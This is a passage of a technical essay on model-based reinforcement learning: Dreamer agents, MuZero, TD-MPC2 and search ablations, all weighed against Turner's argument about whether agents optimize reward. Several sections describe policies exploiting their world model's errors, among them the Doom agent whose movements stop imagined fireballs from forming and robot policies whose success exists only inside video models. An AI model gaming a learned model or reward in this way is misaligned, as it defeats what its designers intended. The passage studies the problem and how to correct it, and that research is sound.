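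DreamerV3 attracted most attention for finding diamonds in Minecraft, a game set in a new random world each time. To get a diamond, a player has to collect wood, make tools from it, use them to mine stone and iron, and make better tools, in a chain of 12 items. Rewards are sparse, and experienced people take about 20 minutes. DreamerV3 found diamonds within 100 million steps in all ten training runs, while no other algorithm in the comparison found any. Each run took nine days on one graphics processor. VPT (video pretraining), an earlier agent from OpenAI, had needed human recordings and 720 processors for nine days.

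Dreamer's version of the game was easier, however. Blocks broke faster than usual, and the agent could craft an item with a single abstract action, while VPT had to use the game's menus with a mouse. DreamerV3 still showed that imagined rollouts of 16 steps can train behaviour that leads to reward much later, as long as the critic's estimates pass value back from later items to earlier ones. During play, the agent samples each action from the actor without looking ahead.

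### What the latent state contains

The actor's input is the world model's latent state, so the information available to the actor depends on how that state is trained. If the state were shaped mainly by predicting reward, it would mostly contain information relevant to reward. Hafner and colleagues tested the influence of different training signals in DreamerV2 and DreamerV3 by preventing one signal at a time from shaping the state.

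Without the training signal from reconstructing images, DreamerV2 did worse on 51 of 55 games, and its median score fell from 1.64 to 0.04. Without the signal from predicting reward, the median was 1.68, and the agent did worse on 22 games, better on 15 and about the same on 18. Hafner and colleagues suggest that a state not shaped to predict past rewards may generalize better to new situations. DreamerV3 gave a similar result on 14 varied tasks without the signals from reward and value predictions. Its performance depended mostly on reconstruction.

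The experiments show that the policy can do well when its input is a general description of the scene, with no special emphasis on reward. Turner expects agents to learn to respond to things in the world that correlate with reward, and such a description contains many of them. The experiments don't show that reward was unimportant to what the policy learned to do, because these agents still learned a reward model and trained their actors on its predictions.

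Training the model to reproduce the whole screen also has a drawback. DreamerV2 did badly at Video Pinball, perhaps because the ball is a single pixel, so leaving it out barely increases the reconstruction error. A state learned from reward might have included the ball.

### Dreamer 4: learning from recordings

A world model can learn from ordinary video if most of what it needs to learn doesn't involve reward. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap built Dreamer 4 on this idea in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (September 2025). The agent learned to play Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without practising in the game.

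Training has three phases. In the first, a large transformer, the type of network used in language models, learns to predict the next video frame in compressed form from earlier frames and the player's mouse and keyboard actions. This phase uses no rewards, and most of the video doesn't need recorded actions. With actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, the model got 85 percent of the benefit of having actions for all of them by one measure of image accuracy, and 100 percent by another.

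In the second phase, the researchers add an input that specifies one of 20 tasks, such as mining iron ore or crafting a stick, and two small networks that read the transformer's internal state. The policy head learns to imitate the recorded players' actions (behavioural cloning), and the reward head learns to predict whether the player has completed the task. The part of the transformer that predicts frames cannot read the task input. If it could, it might learn that diamonds tend to appear when the task is to mine diamonds, and predict them regardless of what the agent does.

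The third phase is reinforcement learning in imagination. The transformer and the reward head stay frozen. The transformer generates rollouts from moments in the recordings, while the policy head chooses the actions and the reward head supplies the rewards. A new value head serves as the critic and learns along with the policy head.

Unlike Dyna-Q, Dreamer 4 never acts in the real environment during training, so it can't discover its world model's errors there. Hafner and colleagues had to limit the harm from those errors in advance.

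Successful moments are rare in the recordings, so half of the training sequences in the second phase come from stretches where a player accomplished one of the tasks. Suppose a certain kind of digging succeeds in 1 percent of ordinary sequences. In the enriched mixture it would appear to succeed about half the time, and a world model trained on that mixture would predict diamonds far too often. The frame predictor therefore trains only on the unfiltered half, which avoids what Hafner and colleagues call "optimistic generations". Cloning uses only the successful half. The reward head learns from both halves, but its task is easier because it mainly has to recognize a success that the frames already show.

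### PMPO keeps the sign and drops the size

Dreamer 4 replaces REINFORCE with a relative called PMPO, which Abbas Abdolmaleki and colleagues published in 2024. It looks at whether each imagined action turned out better or worse than the critic expected, but ignores by how much. Let D⁺ be the set of imagined steps with a positive or zero advantage and D⁻ the set with a negative one. The policy head changes so as to reduce

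L = ½ · (average of ln π(a | s) over D⁻) − ½ · (average of ln π(a | s) over D⁺) + 0.3 · (average of KL[ π ‖ π₀ ])

The first two terms make actions that turned out worse than expected less likely and those that turned out better more likely. The last term keeps the policy close to π₀, the frozen copy of the cloned policy.

In the one-step task, the action 2 goes into D⁺ and the action 0 into D⁻. Without the last term, PMPO would push μ up with a strength of ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1, where REINFORCE gave 4. If every reward were a hundred times larger, REINFORCE would give 400 and PMPO would still give 1. One policy has to learn 20 tasks whose returns may differ in scale, and PMPO weights them equally without the normalization that DreamerV3 needed.

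PMPO can make an action more likely even if it earns less on average, because it ignores how far each result is from the baseline. Suppose action A earns 1 nine times out of ten and loses 20 the tenth time, for an average of −1.1. Action B earns 2 or loses 2 with equal probability, for an average of 0. If the policy chooses each action half the time, the baseline is −0.55. In 100 tries, A would typically beat the baseline 45 times and fall short 5 times, while B would beat it 25 times and fall short 25 times. PMPO makes A more likely because A accounts for most of the good results and few of the bad ones. REINFORCE would make B more likely because it weights each result by its distance from the baseline, so A's rare large losses outweigh its frequent small gains.

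PMPO therefore does not, in general, follow the gradient of expected reward. This probably makes little practical difference in Dreamer 4, because each task's reward is all or nothing, so an action that succeeds more often also gets more reward on average. Still, the phrase "trained to maximize reward", which Hafner and colleagues use for the third phase, is only approximately true of this agent, even if "reward" means predicted reward.

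### The cloned policy as a restraint

The penalty in the last term compares two probabilities for each action, the one under the trained policy π and the one under the cloned policy π₀:

KL[ π ‖ π₀ ] = Σₐ π(a | s) · ln( π(a | s) / π₀(a | s) )

Suppose training has led the policy to choose each of two actions half the time. The penalty is about 1.6 if the recorded players took the first action once in a hundred such situations, and about 6.2 if they took it once in a million. The original PMPO compared the distributions in the opposite direction, which would give about 0.64 and 0.69, so it hardly distinguishes an unusual action from one people almost never take. Hafner and colleagues reversed the direction to keep the policy within "the space of reasonable behaviors".

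The restraint is also useful because the world model learned from the same recordings. It has seen few examples of what follows an action that people almost never take, so its predictions there are the least reliable, and a policy could exploit the errors. The penalty discourages such actions, but it also discourages discoveries, since it doesn't distinguish a brilliant move that no player in the recordings tried from a mistake.

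Turner's revised essay relies on the idea that networks learn most easily by building on what they already know. Dreamer 4's loss function includes a version of this idea. The policy starts out imitating human Minecraft players, and reinforcement learning moves it away from their behavior only where the predicted advantage outweighs the penalty for doing so.

### Diamonds without practice

Hafner and colleagues tested the finished agent in the real game for 1,000 episodes of 60 minutes, each in a new world. It saw only the screen and used the same mouse and keyboard controls as a person. For comparison, they trained another agent by behavioral cloning, starting from Gemma 3, Google's vision-language model, which had already been trained on far more data. They also tested Dreamer 4 after the second phase, before any imagination training. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which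 each agent obtained each item.

| Item | Gemma 3, cloning | Dreamer 4, cloning only | Dreamer 4, complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 98.5 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Stone pickaxe | 76.7 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron ore | 46.3 | 62.9 | 66.7 |
| Iron ingot | 22.5 | 27.8 | 39.5 |
| Iron pickaxe | 11.2 | 16.9 | 29.0 |
| Diamond | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds purely from recordings, but its 0.7 percent success rate amounts to only seven episodes, so the iron pickaxe is a better measure of progress. On that item, the complete agent's success rate is about 18 percentage points higher than the Gemma 3 agent's. About 6 of those points came before reinforcement learning, from cloning on top of a network that had learned to predict the game. Imagination training added the other 12. It also cut the average time to an iron pickaxe from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes in successful episodes.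 It added nothing on the easy early items, because cloning already succeeded nearly every time.

Since the agent never practised in the game, these gains must come from predicted reward. The frozen model was accurate enough that a policy that improved inside it also improved in the game. A person playing inside the model could complete 14 of 16 tasks, compared with 5 in the best earlier Minecraft model. Hafner and colleagues still describe it as far from a full copy of the game. Its memory covers only 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason.

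Hafner and colleagues take the diamonds as evidence that the agent learned long-term strategies, but it had considerable help. During the test, the researchers prompted it with a fixed sequence of 25 instructions for which task to work on, beginning with collecting ten logs and ending with mining diamonds. They therefore supplied the order in which to make the tools, which is the part of the problem most like everyday planning. The policy learned how to do each task when instructed, which can still take minutes of searching and digging.

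Like the agents trained in DreamGym, Dreamer 4 responds to a new instruction at the next step, but a new reward affects its behavior only through further training.

### Work in 2026

Newer systems address the same two problems: detailed predictions take a lot of computation, and a model becomes unreliable when the policy changes. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes two of these systems. Models like Dreamer 4's start each frame from noise and clean it up in several passes, which makes long rollouts slow. Horizon Imagination cleans up several future frames at once. World-VLA-Loop trains robot policies in a model that predicts video and a yes-or-no reward. After the policy improves, World-VLA-Loop adds the policy's rollouts to the model's training data, because a fixed model fails most often in the states that a changed policy reaches. Dreamer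 4 instead keeps the policy close to behavior the model can predict reliably.

Some recent agents still use the pathwise gradient. CausalDreamer, from *Transferable Delay-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Implicit Causal Graph Modeling* (2026), follows DreamerV3's general scheme for learning from imagined rollouts but trains the policy by backpropagating through the model's transitions. *Dream-MPC* (2026) trains an actor and a critic with the first Dreamer's updates and adds model predictive control, in which the agent plans its actions at decision time, using gradients through the model.

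### REINFORCE without an environment

DreamerV3's actor update takes a list of states, actions and advantages. If the same list came from the environment instead of the world model, the update would change the actor's parameters in the same way. REINFORCE therefore has the same effect on the actor as it has on a network in the model-free setting. Turner's corrected claim about the effect of reward also applies to DreamerV3's actor, if we take "reward" to mean mostly predicted reward.

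His picture of reinforcement fits DreamerV3 better than it fits the first Dreamer, because DreamerV3 trains its actor with REINFORCE, which learns only from how sampled actions turned out. But the actor samples those actions in imagination, where it can try them without acting in the real environment and where a good result may come from an error in the world model.

Turner's argument is about the network that training produces, so it can apply to DreamerV3 even if the system as a whole counts as a planner. DreamerV3's training does use a model to find actions with high predicted reward, but a model-free agent's training also searches for actions with high reward, just more slowly and in the real world.

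The choice between REINFORCE and backpropagation also can't determine whether Turner's argument applies. In the one-step task, both estimators average to 4, so with enough samples and small steps they lead to the same policy, with identical parameters. It would be strange if the argument applied to only one of the two resulting agents.

DreamerV3 and Dream-MPC are both model-based agents. DreamerV3's actor learns by the method in Turner's note, while Dream-MPC uses its model to plan when it chooses an action.

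## MuZero and TD-MPC2: agents that search their model before acting

DreamerV3 chooses each action with a single pass through its actor. MuZero and TD-MPC2 also learn a world model and a policy network, but before each action they use the model to compare possible futures by predicted reward. Among agents with learned models, they are the strongest candidates for an exception to Turner's argument. The strength of their case depends on how much of their behaviour comes from the search and how much from the networks that guide it. Several research groups have measured this by switching the search off.

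### From AlphaGo Zero to MuZero

AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, starting from random moves. It and its successor AlphaZero combine a tree search with a neural network that learns from the search's moves and the results of the games. The improved network makes the next search better, so the program becomes "its own teacher" (Google DeepMind, 2017). AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

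AlphaZero applied this approach to other games (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). Both programs search with the true rules of the game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which instead searches with a model it learns from the games it plays. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi, slightly exceeded it in Go, and set a new record across 57 Atari games.

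### How MuZero searches

MuZero's model has three parts. A representation function turns recent observations into a hidden state. A dynamics function takes a hidden state and an action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. A prediction function takes a hidden state and outputs a policy P, which gives each action a probability, and a value v.

Dreamer's latent state has to contain enough information to redraw the camera image. MuZero's hidden state only has to support predictions of reward, value and policy, so it need not resemble the board at all. At each decision, MuZero repeats the following simulation:

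1. Start from the current state. In every state already in the tree, take the action with the highest value of Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).
2. On reaching an action that the search has not yet tried in that state, use the dynamics function to predict the reward and the next state, and add this state to the tree.
3. Use the prediction function to estimate the new state's value, v.
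4. Go back along the path and average the new estimate of the return into the Q of every action on it.

N(s, a) is the number of times the search has taken action a in state s, N(s) is the total for all actions there, and c is about 1.25. For a new state l steps below the current one, the estimate for the first action is

G = r̂₁ + γr̂₂ + … + γˡ⁻¹r̂ₗ + γˡv

where r̂ is predicted reward. MuZero ran 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 per decision in Atari. It then chooses an action according to how often the search took each one from the current state.

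The policy strongly influences a short search. Suppose P is 0.8 for left and 0.2 for right, while every line through left returns 0.5 and every line through right returns 0.7. (This example ignores MuZero's rescaling of Q.) If the first simulation goes left, the search first tries right on the eleventh. After 50 simulations, it has tried the two about equally often. After 800, about 83 percent of its visits have gone right. The search would eventually favour right under any P that gave right some probability, but with a small budget the result still partly reflects the old policy.

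Training then moves P toward those proportions, so the 50-simulation search would push the probability of right from 20 percent toward 50, and the next search would start from the updated P. The reward prediction learns from the rewards the environment gave, and the value prediction learns from several real rewards plus the search's estimate of the rewards after those. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), MuZero matters partly because search improves the training targets and training improves later searches.

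The policy's update makes an action more likely when the search visited it often, even if the agent never took it in the real game. Reward does not appear in this update. Turner's picture of reinforcement fits this worse than it fits DreamerV3, since the network learns to copy the results of planning. The trained policy network is still a function from states to actions, however, and can run without search.

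### How TD-MPC2 searches

A robot with twenty joints has too many possible actions for a simple tree. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, instead compare whole sequences of actions, as PlaNet does, but they add the policy and value function that PlaNet lacks. At each decision, TD-MPC2 draws 512 sequences that look three steps ahead. Some come from running the policy in the model, and the rest from a normal distribution centred at first on the previous plan, shifted by one step. It scores each sequence by

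r̂₀ + γr̂₁ + γ²r̂₂ + γ³Q(s₃, a₃)

where Q is a learned estimate of the return after the third step. It then shifts the distribution toward the sequences with high scores, repeats this for six rounds and takes the first action of the result. That requires 9,216 model evaluations per choice, compared with PlaNet's 120,000 imagined steps.

TD-MPC2 trains its policy to choose actions with high Q-values, with a bonus for varied actions. Nothing trains the policy to reproduce what the planner finds, which matters a lot when someone switches the planner off.

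TD-MPC2 outperformed DreamerV3 across 104 continuous-control tasks. Search can't be credited with the whole advantage, because the two agents also learn different kinds of model and train their policies differently. Hansen and colleagues note that DreamerV3 has done well in games with discrete actions, and that extending TD-MPC2 to such actions remains an open problem.

### Predicted reward and learned value

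Both searches maximize a few steps of predicted reward plus a learned value. The two parts mostly agree if nothing has changed since training, because the value function was also trained on reward, but they can disagree when the reward changes.

Suppose a robot that collects cans must choose between two rooms and stay in the one it enters. Room A used to yield 2 cans per step and room B yielded 1. With γ = 0.9, a steady reward of 1 per step is worth 10, so the value function has learned 20 for A and 10 for B. Someone then swaps the cans, so that A yields 1 per step and B yields 2. An engineer corrects the reward model but does not retrain the value function. The table shows how a search scores each room, with predicted reward first and the discounted value second.

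| Search depth | Room A | Room B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 + 18.0 = 19.0 | 2.0 + 9.0 = 11.0 | A |
| 3 | 2.7 + 14.6 = 17.3 | 5.4 + 7.3 = 12.7 | A |
| 6 | 4.7 + 10.6 = 15.3 | 9.4 + 5.3 = 14.7 | A |
| 7 | 5.2 + 9.6 = 14.8 | 10.4 + 4.8 = 15.2 | B |
| 20 | 8.8 + 2.4 = 11.2 | 17.6 + 1.2 = 18.8 | B |

A robot that searches six steps ahead goes to the worse room even though its reward model is correct and it uses that model at every step. With γ = 0.99, it would have to search 69 steps ahead to choose the better room. TD-MPC2 looks three steps ahead. MuZero's search adds one state per simulation, so with 50 simulations it can look at most 50 steps ahead. In this situation, both agents would keep choosing the worse room until further training corrected the value function.

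The result depends on the reward being spread out over time. If a single large reward lies two steps away, a three-step search responds to it immediately. But MuZero's search, unlike AlphaZero's, uses the network's value estimate even when a line of play reaches the end of the game.

### Playing without the search

In DeepMind's tests, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185. Its network alone, which played the move it rated most probable, was rated 3,055. By the standard formula, a gap that large means the network would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. Yet the network alone was nearly as strong as the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015, which used search and was rated 3,144. Turner is therefore right that such a network plays very well without search.

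MuZero also depends heavily on search in Go. It played as well as a search that used the true rules, even with ten seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as in training. In Atari, its scores improved only slightly with more search and levelled off at around 100 simulations. The network did well there without search, which Schrittwieser and colleagues interpret as a sign that the policy had learned to "internalise the benefits of search".

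*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) separates three uses of MuZero's search. The search can produce the targets that the policy learns to match, choose the actions that generate training data, and choose actions in the final test. The researchers trained versions of the agent with some of these uses removed. The table shows three of them, none of which searches in the final test. Scores are scaled so that an untrained agent gets 0 and full MuZero gets 100.

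| Task | Search for targets only | Search for training data only | Search for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 0 | 28 | 33 |
| Cheetah | 89 | 76 | 95 |
| Humanoid | 77 | 86 | 88 |
| Hero (Atari) | 92 | 109 | 100 |
| Ms. Pacman (Atari) | 46 | 58 | 92 |
| Minipacman | 68 | 105 | 97 |
| Sokoban | 69 | 0 | 88 |
| Go, 9 by 9 board | 49 | 35 | 56 |
| Median | 69 | 67 | 90 |

A version that looked only one step ahead, and only to compute its targets, had a median of 47. Search during training therefore accounts for most of the improvement over that version, and search in the final test adds about ten points. Removing search from the final test had a much larger effect on two tasks. On the acrobot, the score fell from 620 to 203. In Go, the agent's win rate against Pachi, a program that plays like a strong amateur, fell from 72 to 40 percent.

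In most of the tasks, limiting the depth of the search tree during training made little difference to the policy the agent learned, and searching two steps ahead gave reasonable results in Sokoban and Go. This weakens the idea that MuZero's policy stores long plans, since much of what the policy learned could have come from looking a step or two ahead and relying on the value function for the rest.

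### Search that depends on the policy

Hamrick and colleagues ran the opposite test, in which an agent searches without its policy. They used breadth-first search, which examines every action at one depth before going deeper. Performance collapsed, even when they replaced the learned model with the real simulator. In Sokoban, trying every action and choosing the one with the highest value worked much worse than following the policy without search.

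Their explanation is that the value function is least accurate in states reached by actions the policy rarely takes. A search that tries every action will find whichever of these states has the most inflated value and choose actions that lead to it. This resembles model exploitation, except that the error is in the value function and would remain even if the model were perfect.

MuZero's learned model has a similar weakness. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) found that the model was less accurate for policies that differed from those that had collected its data. Tree search without the policy's guidance failed completely in Lunar Lander and the Atari game Breakout. It partly worked in Cart Pole, but much less well than the same search with the true model.

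Such results cast doubt on whether search will let an agent cope with situations its policy never learned. Hamrick and colleagues trained agents on a few Minipacman mazes and tested them on new ones. More search with the learned model raised scores very slightly up to 125 simulations, after which they dropped sharply. Searching with the real simulator helped more, but the agents still did far worse than agents trained directly on the new mazes.

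### TD-MPC2 with planning switched off

*Dream-MPC* tests TD-MPC2 with and without its planner. When the policy acted alone, the average score fell from 657 to 367 on the DeepMind Control tasks and from 761 to 224 on HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid. On Meta-World, a set of tasks for a robot arm, the success rate fell from 67 to 38 percent. Search matters much more for TD-MPC2 on these benchmarks than it does for MuZero in most of Hamrick's tasks.

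BMPC, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, changes TD-MPC2 by training the policy to imitate the planner. In *Dream-MPC*'s test on six tasks with camera images, BMPC averaged about 504 with its planner and 487 without it. The policy alone did slightly better on two tasks, tied on one, and was much worse only on the cartpole task with sparse rewards. These tasks differ from those in the TD-MPC2 comparison, so the two drops aren't directly comparable, but one would expect a smaller drop when the policy has learned to do what the planner does.

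### Where the optimization power comes from

With planning switched off, TD-MPC2 lost 44 percent of its score on DeepMind Control and 71 percent on HumanoidBench. On the harder tasks, it arguably meets Turner's criterion for optimizing reward, which is that most of the optimization power comes from search. BMPC, which trains its policy to agree with the planner, lost about 3 percent and does not meet the criterion. Yet both agents sample action sequences before acting and rank them by predicted reward plus learned value. If the criterion is supposed to identify what an agent pursues, it seems odd that this training should change the answer.

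How much the search contributes also depends on how performance is measured. Elo ratings have no natural zero, so it means nothing that AlphaGo Zero's network alone has 59 percent of the full program's rating. Search would account for nearly all of the program's wins against an opponent rated 4,500, but for none against a beginner, whom the network would beat every time by itself.

There is also no obvious way to divide an agent's score between its policy and its search, because their separate contributions don't add up to the total. *Dream-MPC* tested its own planner with trained BMPC networks on a task in which a humanoid has to run. Policy and search together scored 531, the policy alone 458, and search without the policy 7. Removing search lowers the score by 73 points, which makes search look like a minor refinement, but removing the policy lowers it by 524 and leaves an agent that can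 barely move.

It is also unclear how to count search during training. Hamrick's agents that were tested without search learned much of their skill from searches during training, but when they act they compute only a policy. If the reward changes, those past searches affect what the agent does only through what the policy stored. The ablations measure how much search adds to the score on a fixed reward, where the search and the stored policy usually favour similar actions. A more informative experiment would change the predicted reward so that the two favour different actions, and then see which one the agent follows.

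### Adding search to Dreamer

BMPC moves much of the work of search into a policy, whereas *Dream-MPC* adds a small search to an agent that already has a good policy. The policy generates five short sequences of actions in the model. The planner improves each one with a single step along the gradient of its predicted return, and the agent takes the first action of the best sequence.

With a horizon of three steps, this planner needs 15 model evaluations per choice instead of TD-MPC2's 9,216. The saving in time is much smaller, presumably because a graphics processor evaluates many sequences at once. A decision took about 18 milliseconds with this planner and 19 with BMPC's original one.

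The planner also subtracts a penalty when TD-MPC2's five value estimates disagree, because search tends to find states whose value is overestimated. It therefore doesn't maximize predicted return alone. The planner raised BMPC's mean score across 24 tasks by 20.5 percent, but on one button-pressing task it lowered the success rate from 100 percent with the policy alone to 67 percent.

The researchers also added the planner to Dreamer itself and tested it on four tasks:

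| Task | Dreamer | Dreamer with search | Gradient search without a policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot, swing up | 134 | 147 | 7 |
| Cheetah, run | 751 | 836 | 438 |
| Hopper, hop | 182 | 298 | 3 |
| Walker, run | 575 | 632 | 382 |

The gain on the acrobot is well within the variation between runs, and each task had only three runs. Dreamer with search also learned faster, so some of the improvement may come from better training data rather than from search during the final test. Still, the results suggest that even a brief search can find actions with higher predicted reward than the ones Dreamer's policy chooses.

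Unlike Dreamer, this kind of agent computes predicted reward when it acts. But it starts from the actions its policy would have taken and changes each one only slightly. If the reward moved to the other end of the building, one gradient step on a three-step plan would probably not turn the robot around.

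## Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom agent: a policy that exploits errors in its model

Planners and stored policies both depend on an accurate world model. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, trained an agent for the video game Doom entirely inside a learned model. An early version of the agent did well in the model by moving so that the monsters never fired, but in the real game they fire anyway.

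### Dodging fireballs

In the Take Cover task, monsters across the room shoot fireballs and the player has to dodge them. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. The task counts as solved if the average score over 100 games is above 750.

According to *World Models*, the fuller account, Ha and Schmidhuber first recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained two networks on them. One compresses each picture into 64 numbers, z. The other, a recurrent network with a memory, h, predicts the next z from the current z, h and the agent's action. It also predicts whether the player dies in the next frame. This prediction takes the place of a reward model, because every imagined step the player survives adds 1 to the score.

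The policy, or controller, multiplies z and h by a table of 1,088 weights to get an action. It is tiny compared with the two networks, which have about 6.1 million parameters between them. Ha and Schmidhuber trained it with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that runs many slightly different sets of weights in the model and draws the next batch from around those that survived longest. The method needs only the final score of each rollout. The controller didn't play the real game until training was over.

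In the early experiments, evolution found a controller whose movements kept the monsters from shooting in some rollouts. When a fireball started to form, the agent moved in a way that made it go out. Ha and Schmidhuber attribute this partly to the model being approximate, since it didn't get the number of monsters right. They also point out that the controller could read the model's hidden state, h, which is like letting a player see the game engine's memory. The controller's actions affect the next h, so it could learn movements that lead to hidden states from which no fireball follows.

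### Why added randomness helped

The recurrent network predicts a mixture of several possible outcomes for the next z, each with a weight, and the program samples one. A setting called the temperature, τ, controls how often it samples the unlikely ones. In the usual definition, a weight w becomes proportional to w^(1/τ). Suppose the outcome in which a monster fires has a weight of 0.1 and the one in which it doesn't has 0.9. At τ = 1 the monster fires in 10 percent of samples, at τ = 1.3 in about 16 percent, and at τ = 0.5 in about 1 percent. At τ = 0.1 it fires about once in 3.5 billion samples.

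Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller at each of five temperatures and then tested it in the real game:

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

Random play scores 210 in the real game, and the best agent on the public leaderboard had scored 820. Someone who saw only the scores in the model would have picked the controller trained at temperature 0.10, which scores lower than random play in the real game.

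At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters fail to fire whatever the agent does, so nearly every controller gets a perfect score and evolution has almost no difference in scores to select on. The 0.10 row is therefore not quite a case of exploitation, though people often cite it as one. The extinguished fireballs are a better example, because only certain movements produced that error and the agent learned them in training.

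Randomness helps with both problems. It brings the fireballs back, and it disrupts tricks that depend on the model's memory being in a specific state. But stepping out of a fireball's path still works when the fireball wobbles. Randomness also makes the imagined game harder than the real one. At a temperature of 1.30, the game was so hard that the controller learned less, although its results also varied less.

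Choosing the temperature also required real games, because the scores in the model don't show that 1.15 is best. The instructions for rerunning the code, in *world models experiments* (2018), use 1.25 and list an expected real score above 900. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the shorter paper, asked whether adding plain Gaussian noise to a deterministic network would work as well. Ha and Schmidhuber argue that a mixture is better suited to all-or-nothing events, such as whether a monster fires, but their table compares only temperatures, so it doesn't test the reviewer's alternative.

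### What training in imagination selects for

Let J(π) be the return that a policy π would get in the real environment and Ĵ(π) the return that the model predicts for it. The difference is the model's error for that policy:

Ĵ(π) = J(π) + e(π)

Training in imagination raises Ĵ. It can do this by finding a better policy or one for which the model's error is larger, and the imagined rollouts give no way to tell which it has found.

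This happens even if the model is right on average. Suppose 1,000 policies would each really score 100, and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. The policy that looks best will have a predicted score of about 132 but will really score 100. A stronger optimizer, which compares more policies, will on average pick one with a larger error.

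The usual way of training world models does little to prevent such exploitation. Researchers train the model to predict recorded experience but judge the policy by its return, a problem that Wei and colleagues' survey calls objective mismatch. In Doom, the model visibly miscounted monsters, yet the controller trained at a temperature of 1.15 coped with the error. A missing fireball takes up little of the picture but ruins the policy. The model's error on recordings can also stay low while the policy moves away from the recorded behavior, because imagined experience comes from the current policy, as *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* points out.

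*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines a model as exploitable if one policy has a higher return than another in the model but a lower return in reality. The paper proves that, on large sets of policies, essentially every model is exploitable unless its returns put all policies in the same order as their real returns or are equal for every policy. This doesn't show that training will find such a pair, because the two might be bad policies that no training run would ever choose between.

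The same paper also shows, more surprisingly, that every case of model exploitation has a counterpart in which the model is correct and the reward is wrong. For Doom, the counterpart would be a real game that rewarded players for the movements that put out imagined fireballs. A model-free agent, which has no model to exploit, could learn those movements in that game.

### Robots that succeed only in the model

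Researchers now train robot policies inside large video models, and these policies also exploit errors in the models. The policies are usually vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a video model with about five billion parameters to predict what the camera would show. A small classifier gave a reward of 1 if the task appeared complete in the predicted frames, and GRPO updated the policy.

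During training, Jiang and colleagues tested the policy on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks. Success in the video model could keep rising while success on LIBERO lagged behind. They plot this gap but don't give numbers for it.

*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) identifies an error of this kind. A planner trained through a fixed world model had to pick up cubes. In some failures, its grasp missed the cube, but the model predicted that the cube would attach to the arm anyway.

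*VLAW* (2026) notes that these models are optimistic largely because people mostly record robots succeeding. *MiraBench* (2026) gives an example in which a video model received an instruction describing a robot that tries to lift a milk carton and fails, but the model produced a clean, realistic lift.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured this bias in *World Models Dream of Success*. They took successful demonstrations, altered the actions partway through, for instance by opening the gripper too early, and ran the altered versions to see which failed. On one LIBERO suite, a world model fine-tuned on the official data gave 80 percent of 484 confirmed failures a predicted value above 0.5. This optimism matters more because the model didn't score successes higher than failures. Given a random success and a random failure, it rated the success higher 49.5 percent of the time, which is no better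 than chance.

Several groups have compared success rates in a video model with those outside it:

- *DreamTrue* (2026) tested four policies under 24 conditions in a simulator. The baseline video model's success rates were off by 12.9 percentage points on average, and its line of best fit predicts about 9 percent success for a policy that always fails. The paper's improved model was off by 7.1 points.
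- *ViTacWorld* (2026) paired 600 real robot runs with imagined ones that started from the same observations. The average gap was 12.3 points, with a correlation of 0.86.
- *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 between predicted and real success rates.
- *WoVR+* (2026) found a correlation of 0.97, the highest of these, but from only six pairs of task and policy.

A high correlation supports using the model to rank finished policies without a robot, but it is weaker evidence that the model is safe to train in. *WoVR+* made its comparison before reinforcement learning in the model began, so nothing had yet pushed the policies toward the model's errors. I would be more convinced by the same comparison repeated throughout training. Jiang and colleagues' curves suggest that the match gets worse as training continues.

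Training in a flawed model can still improve performance in the real world. On a real Franka arm, Jiang and colleagues' method raised average success over three tasks from 51 to 80 percent. An earlier method that trained in a fixed video model, without their safeguards, reached about 65 percent.

### Correcting the model with new data

Any agent that keeps acting in the world can correct its model's optimistic errors, as Dyna-Q does in the blocking maze, because its failures become training data for the situations the model got wrong. Random play had been enough for Doom, but for harder tasks Ha and Schmidhuber proposed alternating between real play and retraining.

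An offline agent can learn only from its recordings. If they contain no missed grasps of a certain kind, more training on them won't reveal what happens after one, and the policy's success in the model won't show whether it would succeed in reality.

Jiang and colleagues' experiments show that the source of the new data matters. They trained a world model on 1,500 runs of the original policy, then trained a policy in it that succeeded 75.8 percent of the time on two LIBERO suites. Adding 1,000 more runs of the original policy raised this to 77.5 percent, while adding 1,000 runs of the policy already trained in the model raised it to 82.5 percent.

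The planner with the magic grasps also improved. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* describes running the planner, adding its failures to the world model's training data and retraining the model. On the harder goals, the success rate rose from 83.4 to 88.6 percent with one type of world model and from 66.6 to 84.8 percent with another. The paper does not establish when exploitation will return.

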